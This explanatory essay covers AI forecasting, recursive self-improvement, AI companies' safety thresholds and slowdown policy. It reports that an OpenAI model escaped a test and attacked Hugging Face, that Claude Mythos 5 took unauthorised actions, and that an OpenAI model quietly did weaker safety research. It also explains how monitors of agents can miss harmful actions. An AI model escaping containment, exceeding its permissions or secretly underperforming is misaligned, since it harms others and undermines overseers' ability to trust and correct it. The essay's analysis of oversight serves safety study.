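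In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades. They separate inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use it. The last step is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and regulators are cautious where mistakes can kill people. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, for example, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can't learn many valuable skills without real-world practice, which limits how fast it can improve at them.

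Adoption has been faster than many people expected, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting. That is still only about a thousandth of the world economy, so the main forecast of slow adoption remains plausible. It applies least to AI companies, which can start using a new model for research on the day it works. AI research could therefore become highly automated while most other work changes slowly, at least until the resulting systems are good enough to make adoption easier.

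Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that today's language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that AI needs internal models of how the world works in order to plan. He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance of a good answer after n tokens is

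(1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error in each token, e, is 0.1%, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. But agents now finish tasks that would take a person days, producing far more than 10,000 tokens. The formula fails because it assumes that a model can't fix its mistakes, but agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. Models have also proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they only recombine what they have read.

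LeCun's argument about the physical world has held up better, but it may matter little for AI research, which mostly takes place on computers. It is a stronger objection to the later milestones, which cover virtually every cognitive task. In December 2025, Kokotajlo raised a related doubt when he named learning on the job and learning from few examples as plausible limits of current systems, though he wasn't sure that automating AI research required either. LeCun also predicted in early 2025 that something better would replace the current approach within three to five years, and it is too early to judge that prediction.

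### Does a record of underestimates support forecasts of an explosion?

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but still predicted that by the end of the year models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, whereas they reached 94% by September.

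Progress has also been faster than some other forecasts implied. In the Field interviews, one company researcher guessed that a 40-hour time horizon was about five doublings away. At the then-standard estimate of seven months per doubling, that would have taken until mid-2028, but models got there in a little over a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how Cotra made software forecasts for 2026 in mid-January and considered them much too conservative a month later.

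Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were mostly close, although forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark. Choosing better forecasters may not improve accuracy much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall.

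A run of underestimates is a good reason to expect more progress than the typical forecast implies, but it is much weaker evidence that AI progress will speed up further AI progress. If an ability doubles every four months and forecasters assume it doubles every seven, they will expect it to grow 3.3-fold in a year when it actually grows eightfold. Their forecasts will be too low every year, even though the growth rate never changes. The errors also aren't independent, since one unexpectedly good family of models can beat forecasts about mathematics, coding and revenue at the same time.

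The correction also depends on who made the forecast. "AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures through the summer of 2026, so moving its dates earlier because other forecasters had predicted too little progress would have made them less accurate. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance.

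None of the questions that Todd scored could test what happens after full automation. The question in METR's pilot comes closer because it is about acceleration itself, and it will have an answer by 2029. A threefold increase may be easier to reach than it looked in 2025, because the baseline is the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Any speed-up from reasoning models therefore counts towards the increase, along with the speed-up from AI assistance. A "yes" would confirm that progress had accelerated, but it wouldn't show that AI had caused the acceleration or that the next three years would be faster still.

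## At what point do companies and governments plan to slow the process?

In published safety frameworks, AI companies name dangerous abilities and state what they will do once a model has them. The frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cover automated AI research, because faster research would make every other danger arrive sooner. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. Its policy didn't require it to stop developing models, but it later chose to delay one training run.

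### Three companies' thresholds

A company can define "too fast" by what its models are able to do or by how quickly they are improving. All three companies use both:

| Company | Ability | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | The company observes or expects twice the progress it would make without significant AI help, plausibly because of automation, with more acceleration likely to follow |
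| OpenAI | A research agent better than human scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months running |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

OpenAI's entries describe Critical, the higher of its two levels. The lower level, High, applies when a model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer of their own would have in 2024. Google DeepMind's entries follow the levels it set in September 2025.

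Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the most exact definition. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the rate it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that the threshold refers to the progress of its models, not researchers' productivity.

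OpenAI's speed threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic at about its own threshold but less than halfway to OpenAI's. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a company could clearly pass Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

The companies also promise different things. Once it crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, use AI to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and systematically test its models' alignment. It also wants its own staff to find more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. A company could do all of this without slowing down. Anthropic recommends stricter requirements for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that its models haven't acquired dangerous goals, but says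 it can't promise to follow them alone. It promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. It dropped that pledge in a February 2026 update to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the update the policy's most significant yet.

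OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, makes the strongest promise of the three and sets the highest speed threshold. OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High level until it has reduced the risks enough. At the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development, and it promised to halt development until it had specified them. It still hadn't specified them when it released GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. That essay also says that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore decides by itself whether it has crossed the threshold and which safeguards would be enough.

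Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires adequate security for the weights of any model that reaches a critical level for AI research. It also requires other safeguards before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, but explicitly doesn't require them before Google develops the model further. How much this would slow recursive self-improvement depends mostly on whether Google counts using the model for research on the next one as high-risk internal use.

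### Warnings from ability and warnings from speed

An ability threshold can give a warning before progress speeds up, because a company can test a finished model before putting it to work. But nobody has a good test of whether a model could replace an entire research staff. Companies mostly test single tasks, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says the best of Anthropic's tests had saturated by that month. A test that every new model passes can't distinguish a useful assistant from a replacement. The pace of progress could also double while models still couldn't do some essential part of the job, and a company that watched only for full replacement would miss the speedup.

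A speed threshold would detect that case, but late. Suppose a capabilities index normally rises 15 points a year, and a difference of less than 5 points could be chance. If the pace doubles, the gap between the scores and the old trend grows by 15 points a year, so it takes four months to reach 5 points. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have in eight months at the old pace. OpenAI's threshold has a longer delay because the fivefold pace has to last several months. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would have made as much progress as it would in 15 months at its 2024 pace.

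An earlier warning could come from leading indicators or from forecasts. Leading indicators include the share of research that AI leads and the uplift that staff report. Google allows itself to use such evidence, reasoning that no outsider is likely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. But these indicators can rise a lot while the pace of progress rises only a little. Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on forecasts, because it counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it observes. Forecasts could give the most warning, but outsiders can't check them without seeing the data behind them.

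### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it used at the time, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In its risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the case for it. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected mainly to the small, poorly framed staff survey and to Anthropic's focus on full automation, which left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before then. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests, and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating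 a key field. The lack of public reports was reasonable evidence about a model that customers had been using for months, but it would be very weak evidence about a model that a company had not released.

In August the dispute turned to the speed of progress. Anthropic put its acceleration at less than a factor of two in the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), but added in the private version, which Brinsa quotes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a private indicator and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the early warning threshold, which is meant to come before the danger, had already been crossed. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*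 (2026), however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed it.

The two organisations therefore disagreed much less than "crossed" and "not crossed" suggest. Nobody can measure AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR's later overall estimate of about 2 had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic would have told readers more by publishing a range and the probability it assigned to the figure being above 2. The cause of the acceleration was just as uncertain, though Anthropic, like METR later, thought other factors had started it and AI had helped sustain it.

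Anthropic changed its position in November, in documents for its stock-market listing. In the prospectus as it stood in early November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met it. The next day it filed an amendment declaring the threshold met, because of the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. It didn't specify which models, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement, so the public could have learned of the decision only by reading a securities filing. In that filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

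It isn't clear what the declaration changes. Anthropic has to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. But it based the declaration on models that don't exist yet, so it could argue that no current model has passed it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if they had crossed it when a model is obviously dangerous. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have waited for more data. But Mowshowitz's prediction is hard to test on a threshold that requires so little of Anthropic.

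### Anthropic's figures on oversight and safety research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how well it oversees its agents, including how many agent actions its systems blocked and how many cases those systems sent to people. It also reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. Few companies have published anything comparable, and the figures will be more useful once they cover several years.

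A company can't tell from the number of blocked actions how many harmful ones got through. Suppose agents attempt 100 harmful actions one month and the monitor blocks 90. The next month they attempt 1,000 and it blocks 450. The company can report five times as many blocked actions, even though the monitor has got much worse and the number it misses has risen from 10 to 550. To estimate the miss rate, the company would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor caught. A fall in the number of cases sent to people is just as ambiguous, since the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be missing more harmful actions.

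The 6% figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as safety. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the figure, because Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have examined how it divides its computing power. The figure also isn't comparable with OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the monitored models, because the two percentages are shares of different totals. The amount of computing power doesn't show how good the safety research is, either. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without telling anyone.

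### How much have companies slowed down so far?

OpenAI's largest slowdown, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), began in July 2026 after one of its models escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also introduced a way to pause individual activities. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

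OpenAI reports that the new security measures caused great cost and delay. But it introduced them in response to its models' hacking abilities, so the episode isn't evidence that it would slow down because research was going too fast. Its hacking threshold is as disputed as Anthropic's speed threshold. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

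Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It suspended some tests of its models' hacking abilities too, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has gone further and asked for a general slowdown. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", Chan and Huamani report. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and that the United States negotiate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.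 METR, which was inside Anthropic at the time, found that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

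The two-week wait addresses recursive self-improvement directly, because it delays when a better model starts to speed up research. Researchers keep using the old model in the meantime, so the company loses only the extra progress the new model would have brought. If the new model makes research 10% faster, the wait sets research back by about 1.3 days (14 × (1 − 1/1.1)). If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setback is a week. The measure therefore has the most effect when models are improving fastest, which is desirable, though two weeks is very short.

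The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It makes sense that the effect is so much smaller than the delay, because other companies haven't stopped and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain inputs, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for the delay to matter much to the timeline. The delay may do more good through the security and alignment work Anthropic does in that time.

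### What would a joint slowdown need?

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and society can keep up. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, the company thinks an agreement to do this would have to settle what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who oversees compliance.

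The August dispute suggests that speed would be a poor trigger. If a result of 2 required a pause and 1.97 didn't, every company would have a reason to choose the analysis that gave 1.97. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to apply because companies could agree on whether they had reached it, but it would measure automation only indirectly and might take effect too early or too late.

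Verifying a slowdown is harder still. Anthropic concedes that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and counting chips doesn't reveal what the chips are being used for. Evaluators working inside a company, as some have started to do with Anthropic, could see much more, including which models its researchers use. But they would need permission to report what they find, and METR had only partial permission. Someone would also have to place evaluators in Chinese companies.

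The conditions for ending a pause get less attention. A fixed date is easy to check, but the models may be no safer when it arrives. A safety condition is better in principle. OpenAI has set itself a loose one, holding back its largest run until smaller runs provide more evidence of alignment. However, companies that are losing money every week will push for a lenient interpretation of the evidence. Some of the progress lost during a pause in training can also be made up afterward. If a company kept tripling its computing power each year, it would have about 1.7 times as much after a six-month pause and could restart with a much bigger run.

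The main objection to a slowdown is that it favours the least careful developers. In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a good argument against a long unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against short or undemanding measures, such as a 14-day wait. Any company can also use it to excuse itself by pointing to the others.

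A joint slowdown answers the objection only to the extent that careless developers join it. If some stay out, the participants can lose their lead. Suppose the participants are six months ahead and halve their speed. Outsiders who continue at the old speed gain half a month every month and catch up after a year. If export controls on chips cut the outsiders to three-quarters speed, catching up takes two years. This is probably why Amodei combines pacing with export controls, although the controls make it harder to persuade China to join. He still rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

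### Government proposals

Amodei's second essay outlines legislation for the United States. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing frontier development more generally. The speed limit addresses the feedback loop most directly, but it depends on the kind of measurement that Anthropic and METR couldn't settle in August.

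Existing policy mostly concerns transparency. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, and that the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents. A leaked draft from Anthropic competes with the Frontier Act, a proposed federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft is stronger than the Act in some ways and weaker in others, and would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing.

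California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Laws like California's make it riskier for a company to ignore its own thresholds, but the company can still change those thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

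On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. None of these would limit the speed of AI development, though disclosure and independent checks would make a later limit easier to enforce. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.
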